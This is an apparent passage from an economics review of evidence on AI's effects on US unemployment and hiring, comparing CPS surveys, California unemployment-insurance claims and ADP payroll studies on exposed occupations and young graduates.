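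The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked the same question since 2025. Its first report looked at the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, on the reasoning that large-scale automation would shrink the occupations most at risk. Brookings, a US research organisation, summarised the result as a mostly stable labour market. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

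Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic scored workers' "observed exposure" based on Claude use, then compared unemployment since 2016 between the quarter of workers with the highest scores and the 30% who scored zero. Unemployment rose much more among the unexposed during the pandemic because their jobs were more often in person, and the two groups' rates have moved similarly since then. The difference-in-differences estimate for the period after ChatGPT's release is a small relative rise among exposed workers, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

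Just before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the unexposed workers and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. Among the exposed, 17.4% had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The parallel trends assumption is a strong one for groups this different.

### The smallest change these data can detect

Massenkoff and McCrory calculate from the confidence interval around their estimate that their comparison could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. They call this a ballpark figure that will change as new data arrive.

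A one-percentage-point threshold is low enough to detect large job losses. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the exposed group's unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%, would also exceed the threshold.

But this comparison could easily miss smaller effects. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a quarter of it is a little over 40 million, and one percentage point of unemployment in that group is about 400,000 people. If AI had put some 300,000 exposed workers out of work, the comparison would probably still have shown no significant change. The null result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement up to the time of the study, but weak evidence against the half-point differences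 that other studies find.

The same calculation applies to groups within the top quarter. If AI raised unemployment by three percentage points among software developers and writers, who made up a tenth of the exposed group, and had no effect on anyone else, the whole group's rate would rise by only 0.3 points.

### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory also looked for an effect on hiring. Because the CPS interviews the same people in consecutive months, they could count how many workers aged 22 to 25 reported a job they had not held the month before, and check whether the new job was in an exposed occupation. This measure differs from the usual job-finding rate, which counts only unemployed people.

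In 2024, about 2% of young workers a month continued to start jobs in unexposed occupations, while the share starting jobs in the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they started exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, though this estimate is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

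Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat even though hiring fell. This is possible because many people looking for their first job have no occupation in the CPS, and others leave the labour force. People who were not hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to university. Massenkoff and McCrory add that surveys often record job changes wrongly. The estimated fall in hiring is close to the threshold for statistical significance, so I would treat it as a reason to look at larger datasets and not rely on it alone.

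### Studies that find a relative rise

Ahn and Carollo report that in 2025 Ozkan and Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found some evidence that unemployment had risen more since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. Dominski and Lee reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate design in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025).

Dominski and Lee asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages of its development. Their main measure is the increase in this percentage between the first stage, before language models, and the third, when models could also handle images. Writers and authors had the largest increase in both models' estimates. They compared each occupation's average unemployment from October 2022 to March 2023 with its average two years later, using the same months to remove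 seasonal swings.

With controls for workers' demographics and the type of tasks in each occupation, 10 more points of exposure were associated with an unemployment rate 0.64 percentage points higher when GPT-4o rated exposure and 0.68 points higher when Claude did. Exposure typically differs by about six points between occupations, which corresponds to a difference in unemployment of about 0.4 percentage points.

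The finding depends on the controls. Without them, the estimated increase based on GPT-4o's ratings is only 0.09 points, well within the margin of error. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose unemployment usually rises less in a slowdown, so a raw comparison could hide a real effect of AI. But the adjusted estimate depends on how well the controls capture other differences between occupations. Dominski and Lee do not interpret their estimates as causal.

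The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that AI raised unemployment. Almost all of the relative rise in unemployment came in the first year, between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2023–24. The estimates for the second year were close to zero. Few firms used AI in the first year. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 5% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services in early 2024, rising to 9% by mid-2025. If AI were the cause, the effect should have grown as more firms adopted it.

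Dominski and Lee's explanation is that job losses may appear first as unemployment and later as a smaller occupation, because the CPS counts unemployed people under their last occupation until they find work elsewhere. Employment in exposed occupations fell mostly in the second year, which fits this explanation but is also consistent with a slump in office hiring that began in 2023 for other reasons.

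They also ran the same comparison on earlier periods, before language models could have had any effect. Of 126 estimates covering seven outcomes, 11 were statistically significant, and only one of those pointed in the same direction as the main results. This suggests that exposed occupations were not already on a long decline. It doesn't rule out the effects of other changes that began at about the same time as ChatGPT, such as higher interest rates. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the public CPS files lack the details of the sampling design.

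### Exposure combined with adoption

Ahn and Carollo have the most complete analysis, with data up to May 2026. They first compared workers by exposure alone, using GPT-4's ratings on the beta measure. From the end of 2022, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points among workers in occupations with at least three-quarters of their tasks exposed. It rose by 0.6 points where half to three-quarters of tasks were exposed, and by 0.4 points in each of the two less exposed groups.

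They then divided workers by whether both their occupation's exposure and their industry's AI adoption were above or below the 2025 average. About 6% of job advertisements in computer services mention AI skills, compared with under 1% in hospitals. The first four columns of figures below describe the groups, with rates averaged over 2012 to May 2026. The last column shows the change in unemployment from the end of 2022.

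| Group | Share of labour force | Monthly job-loss rate | Monthly job-finding rate | Average unemployment | Change since 2022 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure, low adoption | 43% | 1.8% | 28.5% | 6.7% | +0.4 |
| Low exposure, high adoption | 6% | 1.5% | 25.3% | 6.2% | Slightly down |
| High exposure, low adoption | 27% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 3.2% | About +0.5 |
| High exposure, high adoption | 24% | 0.7% | 22.9% | 3.4% | Just under +1.0 |

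Unemployment rose most among exposed workers in industries that had adopted AI. This group includes software developers at computer firms, lawyers, accountants at accounting firms, insurance agents and university teachers. Ahn and Carollo also used a higher adoption threshold, which narrowed the group to only about a fifth of the labour force, and found that its unemployment rate rose by 1.2 percentage points. Unemployment rose by about as much among exposed workers in low-adoption industries as among workers with low exposure.

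Combining exposure with adoption makes this pattern harder to explain by something that affects all office work equally, but it doesn't rule out an industry slump. The industries that advertise most for AI skills include computer services, consulting and banking, which may have had troubles of their own after 2022. Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest, for instance, that information firms may have expanded too fast after the pandemic.

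The effect on the national rate is modest. If unemployment in the two high-exposure groups had risen by the same 0.4 points as in the low-exposure, low-adoption group, national unemployment in May 2026 would have been roughly 0.15 points lower. The national rate rose 0.7 points in total from November 2022.

### Slower hiring, not more layoffs

The difference in unemployment between Ahn and Carollo's groups comes mostly from the job-finding rate, which fell steadily from the end of 2022 in the high-exposure, high-adoption group and much less in the others. The separation rate explains very little of it, although job losses edged up among highly exposed workers in 2025 and 2026. This fits the flow formula, in which slower hiring raises unemployment even if layoffs don't increase.

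In November, Kaymak (2026) also found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. This is because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose them faster.

Three other measures from Ahn and Carollo fit a fall in demand for exposed workers:

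- Moves from one employer straight to another fell in every group, and fell further among the most exposed. They began to recover overall in the second half of 2025 but kept falling for the most exposed group.
- There were fewer vacancies per unemployed person in high-exposure occupations than before the pandemic, particularly where adoption was also high. In low-exposure occupations this ratio had largely returned to its old level.
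- Among people who stayed with the same employer, the share reporting that their duties had changed rose faster in the most exposed group from about 2025.

The last of these is the most specific to AI. A slump in hiring would not obviously change what existing employees do, but firms that hand some tasks to AI would probably rearrange the remaining ones. Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms are reorganising jobs more than they are replacing workers.

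They also estimated unemployed people's chances of finding a job from 2023 onwards, adjusting for age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per job seeker in the person's occupation. In a given month, people in the high-exposure, high-adoption group were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job than people in the low-exposure, low-adoption group. People in the high-exposure, low-adoption group were 2.3 points less likely. These figures compare groups within one period, and exposed workers were already slower to find jobs before ChatGPT, so only part of the 7.7-point gap can be new.

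Job finding, job switching and vacancies per job seeker had all recovered somewhat in the high-exposure, high-adoption group by the first half of 2026. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have been holding off on hiring because they were unsure about the economy and what AI would be able to do, and that this uncertainty had begun to ease. If so, AI can reduce hiring in firms that have not yet adopted it, and the effect can fade even while adoption grows.

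### The natural rate of unemployment

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that remains once the ups and downs of the business cycle are set aside. It includes people between jobs and people whose skills do not match the vacancies. Ahn and Carollo used two methods to estimate whether language models have raised it.

Their first method looks at mismatch. When some job seekers have far better chances of finding work than others, and cannot easily move to where the vacancies are, unemployment stays higher. Extending a 1987 model by Jackman and Roper, they approximate the effect of AI on this structural unemployment as:

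change in structural unemployment ≈ U / (α × f × √(2π)) × D

*U* is the unemployment rate, *f* the job-finding rate and *α* a measure of how strongly job finding responds to vacancies. *D* is the increase since late 2022 in how far AI exposure and adoption spread out people's monthly chances of finding a job, measured by the standard deviation. With unemployment of 4%, a job-finding rate of 0.3, an *α* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.8 percentage points, this gives:

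0.04 / (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51) × 0.008 ≈ 0.0014

So structural unemployment rises by about 0.14 percentage points. If *α* is 0.5, the increase is 0.09 points.

*D* is the weakest part of the analysis because Ahn and Carollo estimated the relationship between AI and job finding on data from 2023 onwards, then applied the same coefficients to every month since 2012. With fixed coefficients, the spread can widen only if the characteristics of job seekers change, and one of those characteristics, adoption, rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Part of the increase in *D* therefore follows automatically from the growing number of advertisements that mention AI, whether or not those advertisements made it harder to find work.

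The second method avoids this. For each of the four groups, they separated the monthly job-loss and job-finding rates into a long-run trend, a cycle and noise, leaving out the pandemic months. They put the trends into the flow formula to get a natural rate for each group, then averaged those rates, weighting each group by its share of the labour force. The national natural rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points between December 2022 and mid-2026.

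Ahn and Carollo held one group of workers after another at its December 2022 level to see how much each contributed to the rise in the natural rate. The high-exposure, high-adoption group accounted for 0.12 points of the rise, and exposed workers in low-adoption industries for 0.05. The low-exposure, low-adoption group added another 0.05 points, which they attribute to causes such as immigration. Since the first group is 24% of the labour force, its own natural rate must have risen by about half a point, which is roughly half the rise in its actual unemployment rate.

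Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimates have wide margins of error for every group, and prefer to describe the result as a risk that the natural rate has risen. Their method also assumes a three-year business cycle, because the data cover too short a period to estimate its length. If weak hiring in offices is part of a longer cycle, the estimates would include some of it as a permanent change. The recovery in early 2026 makes that possibility a bit more likely.

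### Recent graduates in summer 2026

New graduates should be among the first hurt when firms stop hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026 and describes their job market as the most challenging in years. That figure does not show whether AI is responsible, since other young people could be struggling just as much to find work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with data up to August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer enrolled. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as each new class starts looking for work. They therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They expected 2026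 to be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to be visible.

Unemployment among young graduates followed its usual seasonal pattern, rising in June and easing in July and August. It did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young workers without degrees.

Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. A study that counts only the officially unemployed therefore misses many young people without work, although here it would have reached the same conclusion about the trend.

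The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. Since young graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute concludes that AI is probably not what is weakening the job market.

These comparisons are useful because they do not depend on any exposure score, but they have two limits. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had been slowly raising graduate unemployment since 2023, their baseline would include part of the effect. Graduates are also a mixed group, so an average that includes nurses and teachers could hide a collapse in hiring of junior programmers.

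### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The table shows the main comparisons. A positive number means that unemployment rose more among exposed workers.

| Study | Exposure score | Comparison | Period | Relative change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Felten index | Top fifth with bottom fifth | 2022 to early 2025 | −0.64 |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | GPT-4's beta | Most exposed with everyone else | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | About +0.2 |
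| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed exposure | Top quarter with the 30% at zero | Before and after ChatGPT's release | Slightly positive, not significant |
| Dominski and Lee | Change in AI models' ratings | Per 10 points of exposure, with controls | Winter 2022–23 to winter 2024–25 | +0.64 to +0.68 |
| Ahn and Carollo | GPT-4's beta | Top 4% with bottom 34% | End of 2022 to May 2026 | +1.0 |
| Ahn and Carollo | GPT-4's beta and adoption | High on both with low on both | End of 2022 to May 2026 | About +0.5 |

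The one-point gap in the fifth row comes from a group that is only 4% of the labour force. Ahn and Carollo's top two groups together make up 23% of the labour force, close to the quarter that Massenkoff and McCrory used. Unemployment in this combined group rose by about 0.7 points on average. The gap with the least exposed group shrinks to about 0.3 points, less than a third of the smallest gap that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. Because the cut-offs differ, one study can report a clear rise and the other no significant change without either being wrong.

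Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a small relative rise in unemployment with GPT-4's beta score but not with the Felten index. The top group on beta includes software developers and programmers, whereas the two jobs at the top of the Felten index are outside computing. If the rise is concentrated in computing, it will appear larger with a score that ranks computing jobs highest.

Low-exposure jobs are more sensitive to the business cycle, so a mild slowdown would normally hit cooks and construction labourers harder than accountants, which fits Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data. Comparing exposed workers with the least exposed fifth can therefore hide an effect of AI. Ahn and Carollo use the same pattern to argue for an AI effect. Since exposed workers usually suffer less in a slowdown, they reason, something specific to those workers must have made their unemployment rise more this time. I find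 that reasonable but incomplete, because interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also have hit exposed workers in particular.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data end in early 2025, more than a year before Ahn and Carollo's. Most studies start from 2022, when the labour market was still recovering from the pandemic, and Fairlie and Wu warn that this makes it hard to choose a base year. If hiring of exposed workers was unusually strong in 2022, a return to normal would look like harm from AI.

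**Remote work.** People can do most exposed jobs from home, so a change in employers' attitude to remote work could be mistaken for an effect of AI. In 2026 Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in occupations that allow remote work. Dominski and Lee's results hardly changed when they added a measure of whether people can do each job from home. Ahn and Carollo also found slower job finding in exposed occupations after allowing for telework, but their check is weak because it implies that teleworking raises a person's monthly chance of finding a job by 73 percentage points. This is probably because only people who already have a job can report teleworking.

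**People without an occupation or outside the labour force.** When Ahn and Carollo gave new entrants estimated exposure scores, unemployment in the least exposed group rose by 0.9 points instead of 0.4. That was still less than the rise in the most exposed group, but the gap between the two groups was only about half as large. People who have stopped looking for work are even harder to classify. Many have no recent job on record, so Ahn and Carollo had to infer their exposure from characteristics such as education. Labour force participation fell after the pandemic among workers in the industries with the highest AI adoption, but the fall began too early for language models to be the obvious cause.

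## Unemployment insurance claims by exposure

Household surveys suggest that unemployment has risen among exposed workers mainly because they take longer to find jobs. Unemployment insurance claims provide a separate check on layoffs, and they cover many more unemployed workers than a survey can. In California alone, workers from highly exposed occupations file about 50,000 claims a month.

Claims leave out new entrants to the workforce and the self-employed, including freelance writers and translators, and AI might affect these groups first. Young people who have worked often haven't earned enough to qualify. Experienced workers who expect to find a job within weeks may not file, especially since California pays at most $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks.

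### How the California tracker scores a claimant

California was the first state to sort its claims by AI exposure. In June 2026, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues introduced the California AI-Unemployment Tracker in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Their research centre, the California Policy Lab at the University of California, updates the tracker every month.

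Claimants choose their last occupation from a list when they file, and nobody checks the choice. The list uses an old classification with broad codes, so one code can cover many modern occupations. Hyman and colleagues score each modern occupation for AI exposure, then give each code the average score of the occupations it covers, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in May 2021.

The code for "computing and account-recording" jobs, for example, covers 15 occupations. General office clerks (exposure score 0.576) make up 21% of its workers, stock clerks (0.182) 20%, and bookkeeping clerks (0.802) and secretaries (0.644) 13% each. The average score across all 15 is 0.533, above the cut-off for high exposure, so a laid-off stock clerk under this code counts as highly exposed. Errors like this make the groups more alike and would tend to hide a real difference between them.

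The tracker's capability score is beta, from Eloundou and colleagues. Its usage score, from the first Anthropic Economic Index, is the share of Claude conversations that involved an occupation's tasks, with conversations on shared tasks split evenly between the occupations. Observed exposure, by contrast, measures how much of a job people do with Claude. Computer programmers account for 6.16% of use, and data entry keyers, with a beta of 0.89, account for 0.02%. The correlation between the two scores is 0.55.

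A claim counts as high-exposure if its score is in the top quarter, at least 0.49 for capability or 0.107 for usage. The 0.107 must be a percentage of Claude use, since even programmers reach only 6.16%. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, and truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group. When Hyman and colleagues narrowed the high group to the top 10%, 5% or 1% of capability scores, the spikes in claims became sharper but the trend stayed the same.

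### No surge across the state

Occupations with high exposure on the capability score accounted for 27.8% of California's claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025. Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase compared with the years before the pandemic. Claims from the high, middle and low groups moved roughly in parallel after ChatGPT's release, and the usage score gave a similar result. The share of claims is also an imperfect measure of risk, because it would rise if more Californians worked in exposed occupations, even if each worker were no more likely to lose a job.

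The newest figures, for October 2026, show no surge either. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), high-exposure claims averaged 49,800 a month over the latest three months on the capability score, down about 1.3% from the previous reading, and 64,500 on the usage score, down about 2.0%. The Lab describes both changes as within the normal range.

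These figures are seasonally adjusted, but the monthly figures published for September were not. September's unadjusted averages fell by 4.4% on the capability score and 9.1% on the usage score, whereas the Lab reported a modest increase for that month after adjustment.

### Graduates, the Bay Area and technology firms

Claims changed more in some groups than in the state as a whole. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in high-exposure jobs rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still about 16,000 in May 2026, nearly a quarter above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose by less.

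Part of the 2023 jump is probably seasonal, because claims tend to peak in summer and the figures aren't seasonally adjusted. The gap between high- and low-exposure graduates was also changing before ChatGPT's release, and Hyman and colleagues say this makes it harder to attribute the later rise to AI. Their comparisons have no conventional margins of error because there is only one number per group each month.

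In the San Francisco Bay Area (here San Francisco and the counties south of it, without Oakland), high-exposure claims similarly rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Hyman and colleagues consider the comparison with high-exposure workers elsewhere in California some of their strongest evidence, because claims from the two groups had not diverged before the release. However, the average exposure of all Bay Area claimants began rising several months earlier, which suggests that technology firms were already cutting staff.

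High-exposure claims also jumped in 2023 in information and professional services, two industries that employ many technology workers, and stayed high in professional services. Hyman and colleagues warn that technology firms were cutting back after hiring rapidly during the remote-work boom, and that high interest rates may have contributed. They think these causes explain the initial rise in 2023 better than they explain why claims are still high in 2026. That is reasonable, but the persistent claims aren't necessarily due to AI, because a weak technology industry can keep cutting jobs for years.

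In the tracker, high-exposure claims rose by similar proportions in every age band from 25 to 65. The charts omit people under 25 because their numbers are small and noisy. Increases were also similar for men and women. High-exposure claims from Asian workers rose by over 25% up to July 2023 and stayed elevated, though the difference from other groups was smaller on the usage score.

### A check against announced layoffs

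Hyman and colleagues also tested whether AI-related layoffs show up in claims. They chose six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and took the planned dates from the legally required advance notices. Claims ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs, jumped in the week they happened and stayed high for several weeks. A disproportionate share came from workers in high-exposure occupations. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

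This shows that claims reflect mass layoffs at large employers, as they would whatever caused the layoffs. The test relies on the employers' own explanations, and a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

It also doesn't show how well the tracker would detect smaller, scattered layoffs. If 58% of laid-off workers file, 3,600 extra layoffs of highly exposed workers in one month would produce about 2,100 claims. That would raise the three-month average by 700, the size of October's fall and well within normal variation. The tracker would probably show widespread office layoffs, but it could miss a few thousand job losses a month.

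### Unemployment risk, 2010 to 2020

Counts of claims have the drawback that a growing occupation produces more of them even if each worker's risk stays the same. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used a rate instead. For each broad occupation group, state and month, they calculated:

unemployment risk = claimants / (claimants + employed)

With 500 claimants and 98,000 employed workers, the unemployment risk is about 0.5%. Claimants here are people receiving benefits, whereas the tracker counts new applications. Unemployment risk therefore rises when job searches get longer as well as when layoffs increase.

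Frank, Ahn and Moro used unemployment claims data from every state for 2010 to 2020 and found that employment is a poor guide to unemployment risk. In Nebraska's computing occupations, for example, employment and unemployment risk rose together, perhaps because some workers can still lose their jobs in growing occupations.

They then tested how well a dozen exposure scores explained differences in risk across occupations, states and months. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation, Frey and Osborne's about 0.1%, and all the scores together 29.8%. A model based on skills, education, state, year and season explained 57.4% without the scores and 75.5% with them.

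Frank, Ahn and Moro interpret the 18-point gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they note that their study does not establish causality. The gain may instead reflect ordinary differences between occupations. The data have only about 22 occupation groups, and a dozen scores together can identify most of them, so the model could learn that construction workers claim benefits more often than teachers, which has little to do with AI. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT by years, so the study is better evidence that no single score is reliable than that AI had been putting people out of work.

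### A rise that began before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to monthly federal data from January 2015 to October 2025. State agencies report claimants for only one week a month, so the researchers multiplied the number by four. In the example above, 500 claimants become 2,000 and the risk becomes 2%. This overstates the risk, because most claimants stay on benefits from one week to the next, but it makes little difference to comparisons between groups.

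The federal data have 22 occupation groups. Frank and colleagues scored each group by the simple average of its detailed occupations' beta scores, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Sales and management both score 0.46, although sales includes cashiers, who are in Ahn and Carollo's least exposed group. The table shows the average risk for seven of the groups.

| Occupation group | Exposure | Risk 2015–19 | Risk 2022 | Risk 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
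|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.74 | 3.84% | 2.45% | 4.57% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.32% | 2.62% | 3.21% | +22% | −3% |
| Business and finance | 0.52 | 3.13% | 1.92% | 2.67% | +39% | −15% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 0.47 | 4.97% | 3.52% | 5.33% | +51% | +7% |
| Transportation | 0.22 | 4.63% | 2.80% | 3.58% | +28% | −23% |
| Food preparation | 0.15 | 2.71% | 2.25% | 2.46% | +9% | −9% |
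| Construction | 0.07 | 11.75% | 8.36% | 8.80% | +5% | −25% |

Risk rose in 20 of the 22 groups after 2022, and mostly by more in the exposed ones. But risk was unusually low in 2022, and only three groups (computing, arts and law) ended up above their 2015–19 average. All three are fairly exposed, so risk has risen for exposed workers relative to others whether the comparison is with 2022 or with 2015–19, though for most exposed workers it is no higher than before the pandemic.

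To see when the gap changed, Frank and colleagues estimated a separate slope, β, for each quarter, relating the logarithm of risk to exposure. The difference in risk between a fully exposed and an unexposed group is 100 × (e^β − 1) percent, so a slope of −0.5 implies 39% lower risk for the fully exposed group. No group is fully exposed or completely unexposed, and the same slope implies 29% lower risk in computing than in construction.

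Fully exposed groups normally had an unemployment risk 20% to 80% lower than unexposed ones. The gap began to close in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release in November, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk among the most exposed groups levelled off after the release. The pattern was the same with the Felten index and with scores based on Claude use.

### What the timing rules out

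The rise in unemployment risk started before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became publicly available earlier, in June 2022, but it is also an unlikely cause because risk was rising at the same time in office, legal and engineering work.

Frank and colleagues suggest other causes from 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, job postings for software developers peaked early in the year and then fell sharply, and a tax change required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' pay, over five years.

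They tested the interest-rate explanation with a series of regressions. Risk appeared to rise strongly in exposed occupations after ChatGPT when the regressions did not allow higher rates to affect those occupations differently. When they did allow for this, the post-ChatGPT effect became slightly negative and statistically insignificant. In one version of the model, a fully exposed occupation has 66% lower risk than an unexposed one when interest rates are zero, but only 19% lower when rates are 5%.

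The regressions can't reliably separate the effects of AI and interest rates, however, because the interest rate was above 3% in only two of the months before ChatGPT's release. High rates and the availability of ChatGPT almost completely overlap, so the estimated effect of interest rates could include an effect of AI. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and argue that it makes November 2022 a bad starting date for studies of AI.

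They also used a statistical method that searches for sudden changes in risk without being given dates in advance. It found one in April 2022 in all five exposure groups, including the least exposed, so that change was not specific to exposed work. The three most exposed groups had another between April and June 2023, after which risk flattened or fell. But the method required at least 12 months between changes, so after placing one in April 2022 it could not place another in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The lack of a detected change that month is therefore weak evidence that risk did not change then.

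AI could still have affected these workers later. If interest rates and the technology slump caused the first rise in risk and then eased, AI may be part of the reason risk did not fall back. Flat risk is consistent with both that explanation and no effect from AI. People who exhaust their benefits also drop out of the data, so the data only partly capture very long job searches, a possible sign of weak hiring.

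The broad groups could hide harm to particular occupations, such as junior programmers or translators. The national figures are simple averages across states, so Wyoming counts as much as Texas. California reported no claimants in computing occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, so the national data mostly leave out the technology workers whose claims rose in the California tracker. Dropping California and three other states with poor records did not change the timing. But unemployment risk in computing occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in California, Washington and Alaska, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

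### Graduates' first jobs

Since new graduates rarely qualify for unemployment benefits, Frank and colleagues also studied LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. They compared each graduating class's share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs. If the class of 2022 took 20% of all jobs started in a month but only 18% of those in the most exposed occupations, the gap would be −10% relative to its overall share.

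The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely to get the most exposed jobs, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally. Graduate hiring therefore seems to have weakened across many good jobs. Payroll data, which cover young workers more directly, are also relevant to whether AI made the decline worse.

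Graduates who started exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024 at first seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, mostly because the data end in December 2024 and so cover less time for recent classes. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs.

They also used course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered skills that language models have. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster. Because the effect is small and students choose their own courses, this is only mild evidence that these skills kept their value.

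One result does fit an effect of AI. Graduates in more exposed occupations used to earn noticeably more, and that advantage shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release. But Revelio estimates each salary from details such as job title, employer and location, and Frank and colleagues could not check the estimates against actual pay.

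## Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations

Unemployment claims leave out most people looking for a first job, so they are a poor measure of whether employers have stopped hiring beginners. Payroll records are a better source because they list all of an employer's staff by age and job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them in the central study in this debate, which they revised in August 2026 with data through June. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused what they found.

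### The payroll sample

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents ADP's gains and losses of clients from being mistaken for hiring and firing. Records for a smaller set of firms go back to January 2018 and cover more of the period before ChatGPT.

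ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 job titles to occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's beta scores. About 30% of workers have no recorded job title, so where possible the researchers used the same worker's occupation from another month. The measured fall in employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth was 12% with these gaps filled and 8% without.

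Compared with the whole economy, the sample has too many large employers, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% in official payroll figures. One likely reason is that the sample leaves out firms that closed.

### How the 19% figure arises

Across all ages, the payroll records show no mass displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% from November 2022, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

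Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations.

For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, 57 worked in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. By June 2026, the more exposed group had shrunk to about 51, while the less exposed group had grown to 47. If the more exposed group had matched the growth elsewhere, it would have reached 63. Young workers' total employment fell only slightly, from 100 to 98.

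The 19% is a gap between two groups, while exposed jobs themselves fell by 11%. Some of the gap may come from young people who took less exposed jobs instead.

The headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, from regressions that allowed for shocks to each firm. The 19% comes from the simpler division above, which gave 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened by four points in about a year.

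### Older workers and the type of AI use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared growth in individual occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. The second column of the next table shows employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, using the firms observed since 2018. The last two columns come from a separate regression that includes automating, augmenting and overall use of Claude together. They show the difference in growth associated with one standard deviation more of each type of use. Asterisks mark estimates statistically significant at the 5% level.

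| Age | Most exposed fifth against least (points) | Automating use (points) | Augmenting use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9* | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

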